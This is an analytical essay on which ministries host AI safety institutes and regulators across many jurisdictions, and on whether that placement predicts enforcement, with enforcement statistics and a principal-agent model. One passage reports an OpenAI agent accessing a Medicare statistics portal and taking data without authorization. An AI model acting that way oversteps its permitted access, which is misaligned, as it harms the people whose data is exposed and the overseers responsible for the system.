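# Which ministry should oversee AI safety, and does placement predict enforcement?

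## What AI safety oversight consists of and how enforcement can be measured

AI safety oversight is government work to identify the dangers of advanced AI models and make their developers limit those dangers. It covers questions such as whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and whether its developer can still stop it once it is running.

Most AI safety oversight is new. Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023, and five other jurisdictions soon followed with similar bodies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. No ministry was the obvious choice for the job, and governments have given it to digital, science, industry and security ministries, to the offices around the head of government, and to separate agencies.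 Whether a regulator's placement affects how strictly it enforces rules is an old question, and much of the usable evidence comes from bank examiners, privacy authorities and safety inspectors.

### The jobs inside "oversight"

The word covers at least five jobs:

- testing models, which means running them through tasks to see what they can do and how they fail
- setting standards for how companies should test and secure their models, usually without legal force
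- writing binding rules
- receiving reports when something goes wrong
- investigating companies and punishing those that broke the rules

A government can spread these functions over several bodies, as Britain does. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and has been part of the Cabinet Office since a reorganization announced in July 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport handles online safety policy. Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigates firms under the Online Safety Act and can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). Incident reporting is still only planned. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to consider, through a cybersecurity bill, how operators might report serious AI incidents and near misses.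 On standards, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that AISI help write requirements for private testing firms and that the national accreditation service certify firms against them.

An authority that learns of an AI incident is not always required to act on it. Under the EU's AI Act, when a high-risk AI system causes a serious incident, the authority that is notified must respond, for example with a market recall. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that for the most powerful general-purpose models, the law leaves the response to the European Commission's discretion. Some testing may also be done outside government. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which independent organizations check AI companies and a public body decides which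 organizations qualify. That body could be part of a regulatory agency or stand alone.

For a question about enforcement, the most important distinction is between evaluation bodies, which test models and advise, and regulators, which have legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan were all evaluation bodies; IAPS lists the absence of regulatory powers among their defining traits. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, surveyed governments outside the United States and China and found eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Six of the 136 provisions on testing and verification in their sample are in binding law. Because most AI safety institutes have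 no enforcement powers, it makes little sense to ask whether they enforce weakly.

### What a body's home is made of

"Placement" here means where a body sits in government. It covers which parent ministry houses, funds or sponsors the body, who appoints and can dismiss its head, who sets its budget, and who can overrule its decisions. Two agencies inside the same industry ministry can differ on all of these points except the parent ministry. For example, one may have income from fees and a director with a fixed term, while the other is led by a civil servant whom the minister can reassign at short notice. Formal independence is legal protection against instruction, dismissal or budget pressure, and it may not produce independence in practice.

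Budgets should be examined separately because a legislature can constrain an agency without changing its statute. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress authorized larger budgets for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Velikonja (2016) reports in *Reporting Agency Performance* that in both 2014 and 2015, Congress appropriated about a third less than it had authorized.

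Legal powers need to be recorded separately from placement, even though the same statute usually sets both. If a body in a security ministry can levy fines and one in a science ministry cannot, the difference in their fines is not evidence that placement affects enforcement.

Governments commonly place AI safety oversight in one of six types of institution. A digital ministry typically looks after telecoms and online services. A science ministry funds research and is used to hiring technical people. An industry ministry exists largely to help firms grow, so it nearly always has a promotional mandate, meaning a legal or political duty to help the industry that the same ministry may have to restrain. Security bodies, which include interior and defense ministries and cyber agencies, can handle secret information. A body at the center of government works close to the head of government, which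 brings access and political exposure. An independent regulator sits outside the ministries, normally under a board or commissioner with some statutory protection.

Real cases blur these types, since an office without "industry" in its title can also promote AI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the spread of AI through the civil service. The same reorganization set up an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, partly to pursue AI's opportunities for growth.

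### Measuring how hard a body enforces

Enforcement vigor is how readily and how strongly a body uses its powers, relative to the violations and firms within its reach. Comparisons of AI oversight do not yet measure it. Schwab and colleagues code a body's formal powers but not whether it has the staff or money to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores documented policy and does not estimate enforcement success. Measuring enforcement vigor therefore means relying on what agencies count, and those counts can easily mislead.

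Staff and budget are the first measures to consider because they are easy to find. They measure an agency's capacity to enforce rather than how much it enforces, since an agency can hire two hundred inspectors and assign them to write guidance. They also mean little unless we know how many firms the inspectors must cover.

The number of investigations opened is a better measure, but opening one takes little effort. The SEC issued 223 formal orders of investigation in fiscal 2008 and 576 in fiscal 2014. Its enforcement actions did not double over that period, even on the most generous count, and Velikonja could not tell from the published figures whether the agency was dropping more cases or had changed how it counted them.

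Counts of binding orders and formal actions can mislead, although they look more solid. The SEC announced a record 755 enforcement actions for fiscal 2014. Velikonja found that 254 were follow-on proceedings, typically to bar somebody from the profession after an earlier case over the same misconduct, and another 112 concerned companies that had failed to file reports on time, which leaves 389. Without such cases, the agency's core enforcement was flat from 2002 to 2014. Easy cases can also inflate a total. For example, one rule on short selling before a share offering requires no proof of intent. The SEC brought two cases under it in fiscal 2012, 23 the next year and 30 the year after, and filed most of the later ones in September, the last month of its fiscal year.

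Fines are probably the worst single measure of enforcement, though they attract headlines. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025 and received 16,160 new cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. A single decision, against TikTok, accounts for €530 million of that total. If that decision had come in January 2026, the 2025 total would have been about €0.77 million for almost the same work by the same staff.

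Counting only the fines that survive appeal and get paid can understate enforcement. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, the regulator has imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half of one percent, with €17 million of that coming from one fine on Meta. In Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. Nearly all the large fines are under appeal, so for now the collection rate mostly reflects court schedules and companies' willingness to litigate. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains that fines are also hard to recover from overseas sites with no British assets.

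Time to decision has the opposite problem, because an agency can improve it by abandoning investigations. Velikonja notes that the US derivatives regulator used to report the share of investigations it closed within twelve months and, when the results worsened, planned to extend the threshold to eighteen. The law can also require steps that take time. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can rule against it. Its investigation of X over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok was under way by early February 2026 and still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed its scope, according to Digital Policy Alert. Delay doesn't track the size of the case either. The Irish inquiry into the University of Limerick, which appears from its reference number to have started in 2019, ended in December 2025 with a fine of €98,000.

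Enforcement is harder to measure across agencies because each compiles its statistics differently. Velikonja considers it meaningless to compare financial enforcement agencies by their published numbers. Even within one agency, the method may be loose. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the SEC write down its procedures for compiling its enforcement statistics.

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Regulators A and B enforce the same rule against different firms.

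| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in a year | 200 | 50 |
| Violations acted on | 10 (5%) | 30 (60%) |
| Average fine | €20 million | €1 million |
| Total fines imposed | €200 million | €30 million |
| Fines imposed per violation | €1 million | €0.6 million |
| Share of fines surviving appeal | 50% | 100% |
| Fines collected per violation | €0.5 million | €0.6 million |
| Firm's typical gain from a violation | €2 million | €0.4 million |

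A's total fines are nearly seven times B's, but B acts on twelve times the share of violations. The expected fine per violation is the chance of action, times the average fine, times the share that survives appeal, and it is slightly higher under B. The last row matters more than any of these measures. A firm under A expects to gain €2 million from breaking the rule and lose €0.5 million. Breaking the rule is therefore profitable under A but not under B.

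In practice, nobody knows how many violations took place, only how many came to light. A regulator that searches harder will find more violations, which may lower its score. A workable approach is to read several measures together and divide by something countable, such as firms supervised or complaints received, though neither equals the number of violations.

### Three things that look like weakness

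If a body scores low on all of these measures, the cause may be capture, in which a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of those it regulates. The body may instead have a promotional mandate, which requires officials to weigh the industry's growth. Or it may lack the power to do more.

Missing legal power is the easiest to identify because it can be checked against the statute. Ofcom said it left xAI, the company that makes Grok, out of its investigation into the chatbot because the Online Safety Act limits what the regulator can do about images that people create with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). AISI is in a weaker position because it has no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. When the White House reportedly asked AI companies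 in September 2026 to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, the institute could not force the companies to share them. Access came back after 17 days.

A promotional mandate is also recorded in a law or a minister's instructions, but an agency can have one and still enforce vigorously. Capture is the hardest explanation to establish because it appears only in a pattern of decisions, where a body that had the power and staff to act kept choosing what the firms preferred. The explanations can also reinforce each other. An institute that can examine models only with developers' permission has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and IAPS reports that some analysts worry closeness to industry could make the institutes less impartial.

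### What a fair test would need

Testing whether placement itself changes enforcement requires comparing bodies that have similar powers, oversee similar firms, and were not placed in a ministry because of the enforcement expected there. Real cases most often fail the third condition. A government that wants light enforcement may put its regulator in the industry ministry for that reason. Observers may then attribute the light enforcement to the ministry, even though the government decided on it before choosing where to put the regulator.

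Banking offers a rare case that comes close to testing whether enforcement depends on which agency does it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used a 1994 US law under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules, and the schedule determines which one examines a bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 through 2010. Federal examiners downgraded a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the gap was widest on the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. The true difference may be larger, since banks seem to have tidied their books before federal examinations. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank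 failures.

The study partly explains why. State supervisors were more lenient where they were short of money and skilled staff, and where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they were protecting the local economy. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" of officials hoping for jobs in the industry. So the leniency that people often attribute to capture came from thin resources and from concern for local prosperity, which works much like a promotional mandate. Still, state and federal supervisors differ in several ways, and neither is a ministry. The result shows that who enforces a rule can matter a great deal, but not that moving an agency from one ministry to another would have a comparable effect.

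Governments do not rotate AI companies between ministries, so evidence on whether placement affects AI enforcement has to come from weaker comparisons. Researchers can compare countries that gave the same law to differently placed bodies, but those countries also differ in many other ways. Researchers can also compare one body's enforcement before and after it moved, but whatever prompted the move, such as a scandal or a change of government, may itself have changed enforcement.

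## Where governments have placed AI safety work

Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions provision by provision and produced the fullest list of public bodies that work on general-purpose AI and their legal powers. Most of these bodies are ordinary ministries and older regulators. Few of the bodies that governments created for AI have any enforcement powers.

### A count of 144 bodies

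The sample consists of the EU and nineteen countries. Four are in Europe (Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland), four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru) and three in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa). The rest are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. None of them hosted a frontier developer at the end of July 2026. The definition of "frontier" comes from a California law, which sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but both fall below that threshold. These governments are therefore mostly trying to oversee models from the United States and China, whose developers they can neither license nor tax.

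Five researchers read statutes, regulations, official guidance, strategies and bills, and did not accept summaries or press reports as sources. They used the same eight-step test to decide whether each document deals with general-purpose AI. From the 101 documents that passed, they extracted 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and handling serious incidents. Many of the passages and codes came from a language model, and a researcher checked these against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers also recorded every public body these documents named, its type, whether it predated AI policy, and whether it had enforcement powers.

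The resulting list has 144 bodies. Governments created only 31 of them for AI. Another 84 already existed and later received a formal AI mandate. The other 29 have no formal AI mandate but affect AI through older duties. Ministries and departments are the largest group, with 53, followed by 33 sector regulators, such as financial supervisors, 21 advisory bodies, and 15 data protection authorities (DPAs), which enforce privacy law. Nine bodies count as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them, including the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, have no enforcement powers.

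Of the 144 bodies on the list, 48% (about 69) have enforcement powers, 14% have limited ones, and 37% have none. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI (13%) have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two federal bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. That leaves roughly 65 of the 113 older bodies, or about 58%, with enforcement powers.

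This gap exists because a financial supervisor can apply its existing powers to a bank's use of AI without waiting for the legislature, whereas a new institute usually has only the powers that a new law gives it. The ten national evaluation bodies in the sample, in Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, have received no such powers. Even the EU's AI Office, which can act on test results, has no specific duty to watch for breaches of AI prohibitions. Where a jurisdiction names an independent monitor for such breaches, it always chooses an older institution, such as a court, a police force or a procurement ministry.

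The researchers also looked at how each jurisdiction's documents fit together, and found six patterns:

- South Korea has a single AI statute with a detailed decree beneath it.
- France and Germany get their binding rules from the EU and add guidance and strategies of their own.
- Britain and Australia spread the subject over many documents, most of them non-binding. Singapore is similar, though it has more binding law.
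- Kenya has a national strategy and a bill still in committee. Brazil partly fits here, but three binding instruments are already in force there.
- Taiwan and the Emirates have binding rules only in particular areas, and govern AI in general through guidance.
- Chile and Nigeria have one unpassed bill each.

Where governments rely mainly on guidance, its force depends heavily on who issues it. Schwab and colleagues treat a recommendation that firms "should" do something as enforceable only if the issuing body has enforcement powers. By that rule, 55 recommendations are enforceable and 126 are not. Four financial-sector documents, from the Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel, contain 15 of the 55, though none of the four creates a statutory duty. Firms take them seriously because they already answer to the issuing authority. An expert reviewer noted that a financial firm that ignores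 the Emirati central bank's AI guidance risks losing its license. However, a financial supervisor has authority only over the firms it licenses, and those are rarely the firms that build the models.

Japan is a more extreme case. The sample includes no binding Japanese law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of screening telecoms suppliers on national security grounds, where the ministry's guidance did not name the target but everyone understood which supplier it meant. A column recording legal powers would therefore understate what a Japanese ministry can do. The researchers acknowledge that their coding would have missed this without the interview.

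The mapping has important limits for comparing ministries. It leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It also excludes defense and national security documents because so many are unpublished, so it probably undercounts security bodies. A body appears only if one of the documents names it. The coding scheme draws partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU's top marks for completeness partly reflect the scheme's design. The mapping covers the law as written on 30 July 2026 and has no data on whether anyone has used the powers it records.

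### Institutes in industry ministries

Australia, Canada and Japan all put their evaluation bodies under ministries that also exist to help industry grow.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The responsible ministers, Ayres and Charlton, announced it in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. They said it would assess new AI capabilities, advise on gaps in the law and work directly with regulators. They justified it partly as a way to promote AI, arguing that the technology could attract investment and raise productivity, and that people would need confidence in its safety before they used it. This is a reasonable argument for having an institute, but the ministers did not explain why they put it in the industry department. Other governments have mostly done the same, giving reasons for creating a body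 but few for where they put it.

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 within the department for innovation, science and economic development. It has since been renamed Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the government's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, commits to expanding it. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the work is split between one body that runs academic research programs and another that does research at the government's direction. The national research council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. The expert did not expect a general AI law and attributed Canada's preference for sector-by-sector rules to the priority it gives commercialization. If that is right, industrial policy has shaped Canada's law itself, apart from any effect on enforcement. The same expert said the country's voluntary code has little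 weight because major frontier developers have not signed it.

Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy, trade and industry ministry. The institute cannot order a developer to change a model, but the government has some leverage as a customer. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and provides for testing before release and after major model updates. These conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

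### Science and digital ministries

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 in a state research laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its director said at the launch that it was not a regulator and would help Korean AI companies by reducing risks that held back their competitiveness. A science ministry can evidently have as strong a mandate to promote industry as an industry ministry.

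The same ministry is responsible for South Korea's AI Framework Act, which puts binding risk-management and assessment duties on AI companies, so the ministry has legal authority that its institute lacks. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act creates no channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The only route they could identify runs through the financial supervisor and would be no use for a hospital accident, for example. The Act also exempts AI used solely for national defense or security and leaves the exemption's details to a presidential decree.

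India's government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, as part of a program that also funds computing power and AI startups. Its 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies can report without threat of a penalty. A committee on AI in finance similarly recommended tolerance toward firms that disclose problems in good faith. India is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that treats the absence of a penalty as a deliberate choice. However, its computer emergency team still requires reports of certain cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks, within six hours.

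A university research center became Singapore's AI safety institute in 2024, with funding from the digital ministry's media and technology agency. Singapore has mainly contributed testing methods. Its AI Verify toolkit lists specific technical attacks for developers to test for, which few other governments' toolkits do. None of this testing guidance is binding. The only firm commitment on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found was the government's own promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models.

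India and Singapore have concentrated on publishing testing methods for others to use, while Britain, Canada and Japan do more of the testing themselves. None of these countries' institutes can make a developer fix what a test finds.

### The center of government and security bodies

France announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity for it. The prime minister's secretariat for defense and national security steers it together with the economy ministry, so a ministry that promotes industry shares control with a security body. Existing organizations, including the national cybersecurity agency and a computer science institute, do the testing. France has no binding general-purpose AI rules of its own, and its institute has no enforcement powers.

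Britain moved its AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. In the same month, Australia put a new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet but left its existing institute where it was. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese and his colleagues Ayres and Charlton explained that they chose this location to speed up the introduction of new national AI standards. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that the office would coordinate the design of those standards and bring together AI work from across government.

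Safety was a small part of the original plan. The standards that Albanese and colleagues described in July mostly concerned large data centers, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also promised faster approvals for investors and protection for artists whose work might be used to train AI. A prime minister's department can settle disputes between ministries on all of these, which is a good reason to put coordination there, but its value for inspecting companies is less obvious.

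### Australia's planned regulator

At the end of 2025, Australia had no plans for a dedicated AI regulator. Its National AI Plan left existing regulators to deal with AI harms in their own fields, with advice from the institute. According to Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan*, the government also dropped the mandatory guardrails it had consulted on.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got into a public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and took information without authorization. The government learned of the intrusion three months later, in September, and only because OpenAI chose to report it. The company emailed a generic public inbox, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). The direct consequences were minor, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said,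 and it is not clear that the breach violated any Australian law.

On 10 November, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have six duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and deployment
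- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government of cybersecurity incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as the standards change with the technology

Notification would have to be rapid and would cover "misaligned behavior", meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Financial penalties would apply, but the government has not yet set the amounts.

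Ministers are also considering criminal law. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious violations of the new rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another option from the review, an offense of failing to prevent harm. It would apply if a company's model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

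Reports of the announcement did not name a parent department for the regulator, but they did say that the AI Safety Institute, which stays in the industry department, would test the models. This could matter as much as which department oversees the regulator. A regulator that relies on another department's tests can act only on what those tests find, so the industry department might influence enforcement through the institute's budget or choice of models to test. There is no evidence that it has done so. The risk would be smaller if the regulator could commission its own tests.

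The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also criticized the plan, asking where the people qualified to test high-risk models and investigate incidents would come from. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI. She reportedly wanted the country to attract the computing capacity used to train models and named copyright licensing as the main barrier. On her view, effective regulation would depend on promoting the industry. The government plans to put the safety duties in the same bill as the data center and copyright rules, and expects to pass it in early 2027.

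The effect of placement will be hard to isolate in Australia. If the regulator turns out to be strict, that may be due more to the Medicare breach than to the department that hosts it.

### National authorities under the EU's AI Act

The EU comes closer to a useful comparison because one law gives similar powers to authorities in very different parts of government. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, are the main enforcers for AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Anyone can complain to them.

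Each member state had to choose its authorities by 2 August 2025 and designate one as its contact point. Marcelin (2026) noted in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries seven months after the deadline. The number was still eight in mid-April 2026, and three of those designations (Spain, Luxembourg and Slovenia) were awaiting final adoption. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that fails to designate an authority.

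The eight choices have little in common. Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovenia picked their communications regulators. Luxembourg picked its data protection authority, Latvia its consumer protection center and Italy its cybersecurity agency. Spain has a new agency for AI supervision, and Ireland named a government minister.

A country with a blank on the list may still have done something, and the five countries below differ more than they appear to on the list.

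**Spain** moved first, creating its AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act had passed. It placed AESIA under the ministry responsible for digital transformation. Despite this early start, the agency's formal designation was still pending in April 2026.

**Ireland** listed the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, whose portfolio includes helping businesses grow. This is the clearest case on the list of combining business promotion with AI supervision. The arrangement may be temporary, since the government plans to have a national AI office take over the coordinating role. Ireland also divided the supervision itself among many existing regulators.

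**Germany** had no entry. A draft law published in September 2025 named the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecoms, energy and other networks. The agency is large and experienced, and its staff are used to dealing with powerful companies, but it does not specialize in AI.

**France** had no entry either. In September 2025, its economy ministry proposed sharing the work among existing authorities, with the ministry's consumer protection and anti-fraud directorate as the contact point. Complaints about AI could then go to different regulators depending on the product.

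**Hungary's** entry was also blank, although its implementing rules of late 2025 gave market surveillance to the minister responsible for enterprise development. This resembles Ireland's choice, but the two countries have very different administrations, so it would be rash to predict similar enforcement from the similar job titles.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. This rule covers how they make decisions. It does not require an authority to be outside a ministry, have its own budget or have a head whom ministers cannot dismiss. EU privacy law is much stricter, requiring DPAs to act with "complete independence" and forbidding them to take instructions from anyone. The AI Act comes close to that standard only for certain sensitive uses, such as some police and border control systems, where the supervisor must be a DPA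 or a body that meets equivalent conditions. Ireland's choice of a minister therefore appears compatible with the Act, provided that the minister's other responsibilities do not influence individual cases, which an outsider would find hard to check.

### Type of home and legal power

The table lists the main bodies discussed here. For the national institutes outside Australia and Britain, it gives the parent ministry when each was founded. The EU's national authorities are those on the Commission's list in April 2026.

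| Country | Body | Parent ministry | Functions | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry, Science and Resources | Tests models, advises regulators | No |
| Australia | Office of AI | Prime Minister and Cabinet | Coordinates AI standards | No |
| Australia | AI safety regulator (proposed) | Not named at announcement | Enforces safety and security standards | Yes, if the law passes |
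| Britain | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Tests models | No |
| Canada | Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Research and testing | No |
| France | INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordinates testing by existing bodies | No |
| India | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Information Technology | Research and testing methods | No |
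| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Economy, Trade and Industry | Testing and guidance | No |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | University center with digital ministry funding | Research and testing methods | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Science and ICT | Research and testing | No |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Is itself a ministry | Administers the AI Framework Act | Yes |
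| EU | AI Office | European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models | Yes |
| Cyprus, Lithuania, Slovenia | Communications regulators | Outside the ministries | AI Act supervision | Yes (Slovenia pending) |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Is itself a minister | AI Act supervision | Yes |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Prime minister's office | AI Act supervision | Yes |
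| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Economics | AI Act supervision | Yes |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection | Outside the ministries | AI Act supervision | Yes (pending) |
| Spain | AESIA | Digital Transformation | AI Act supervision | Yes (pending) |

Governments set up all eight national institutes in the table to test models and gave none of them the power to impose penalties, whether they placed the institute in an industry, science or digital ministry or at the center of government. Among these institutes, function predicts legal power but placement does not.

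Placement and enforcement power are correlated when the comparison includes regulators. Bodies outside ministries tend to be regulators with powers from older laws, while the new bodies inside ministries tend to be institutes without enforcement powers. But moving Canada's institute out of its ministry would not give it the power to fine anyone. Nor does a body have to be outside a ministry to have such powers, since South Korea's science ministry can enforce the law, although its institute cannot.

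Comparing the EU's national authorities avoids much of this problem, because a consumer agency in Latvia and a minister in Ireland apply the same regulation. The comparison will still require care, because a country can appoint several authorities, and the one on the Commission's list may handle only some of the cases. Banks and police forces may answer to a different supervisor. Countries also chose their authorities for reasons that could themselves affect enforcement, such as which existing agency had competent staff to spare.

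## Why the parent ministry might change enforcement, and why it might not

Ireland's enterprise minister helps businesses grow and, under the EU's AI Act, supervises AI systems. The first job could weaken the second in several ways. Officials may neglect enforcement because its results are hard to see. Ministers may tell officials to be lenient, firms may win officials over, or officials may gradually come to see problems as a business ministry does. Each possibility has its own theory, and each theory predicts different effects when a regulator moves to another ministry. Placement may also have no effect and only reflect what a government already wanted.

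### Effort goes where results show

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who pays a worker to do several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a school pays teachers according to test scores in basic skills. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. This can happen even if teachers are hardworking and honest, because their hours are limited and the scheme rewards time spent on the tested skills more.

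In the model, the worker chooses an amount of effort t, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of it and pays at a rate α per unit of measured performance. The noise makes the worker's income uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. With a single task, the two sides together gain

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

where B is the value of the work to the employer, C is its cost to the worker, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The last term grows with σ², so the best pay rate for a badly measured task is low. With several tasks, the result is less obvious. If the tasks compete for the same hours, the employer should also pay a low rate for the tasks that are easy to measure, because a high rate would draw effort away from the others. Sometimes a fixed salary is best.

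An employer can also keep a worker from neglecting a task that is hard to measure by restricting what else the worker may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be tightest where the main job is hardest to measure. If there are two workers, one should get the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other should get the rest, and they should never share a task. The employer can then reward the second worker generously without distorting the first one's work.

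This is the economic case for keeping AI enforcement away from AI promotion. People notice when a ministry attracts a data center, but few will ever know that it prevented an accident by making a developer fix a dangerous AI model. But Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about firms, and they warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. For instance, a factory cannot always put one person in charge of output and another in charge of quality.

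*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the argument to US federal agencies. Congress cannot pay an agency by results, but it can cut the agency's budget, shrink its jurisdiction or call its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber concludes that agencies will do too little on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen without capture, and even when officials share Congress's aims, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to judge them by what it can measure.

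Many agencies have such conflicts. The Food and Drug Administration must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also review new drugs quickly. The Forest Service has to produce timber and protect wilderness. According to Biber, there was evidence that as timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened areas it had once closed to commercial logging. In 1964, Congress took the decision away from the service, and since then only Congress has been able to create or abolish a wilderness area.

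The theory applies only where the goals conflict. When work on one goal makes the other easier, an agency will do both better by combining them. Australia's ministers made roughly this argument when they said people need confidence in AI's safety before they will use it. The argument is plausible for a rule that prevents scandals in hospitals, since a scandal at one would put others off buying AI, but much less plausible for an order that delays the release of a profitable model by three months.

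### An invented example

A small model, made up for illustration and with no data behind it, shows how a body might divide its time. The body has one unit of effort and spends p on promotion and e on enforcement. Its parent ministry gives promotion a weight w and enforcement a weight 1 − w. Promotion always shows results, but officials get credit for averting a harm only if somebody notices, which happens with probability q. The body maximizes

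w√p + (1 − w)q√e, where p + e = 1.

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before. At the best split, an extra hour is worth the same on either task, so w/√p = (1 − w)q/√e. Rearranging gives

e/p = ((1 − w)q/w)².

Suppose the ministry cares equally about both tasks (w = 0.5) and half of the averted harm becomes known (q = 0.5). Then e/p is 0.25, and enforcement gets 20% of the effort. The table compares this case with five variations.

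| Case | w | q | Budget | Share spent on enforcement | Total enforcement effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Body moves to a ministry that cares less about promotion | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Body stays, and all averted harm comes to light | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Body stays, and its budget doubles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Body moves but loses technical staff | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 26% | 0.26 |
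| Body moves but loses half its budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.35 |

Moving the body has the largest effect here, but a government can get much of the gain without moving it. Publishing test results or requiring reports of near misses would raise q, because outsiders would see what nearly went wrong. More money also increases enforcement, even though the share stays at 20%.

The fifth case assumes that the body moves without the specialists who could recognize an averted harm, so q falls to 0.2 and most of the gain from moving disappears. If q fell below about 0.17, the body would enforce less than before the move.

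The sizes of these effects are unreliable because the square roots make the split very sensitive to w, and a different formula would give different percentages. The model also assumes that officials follow the ministry's priorities exactly, but officials at a regulator with strong legal protection might not.

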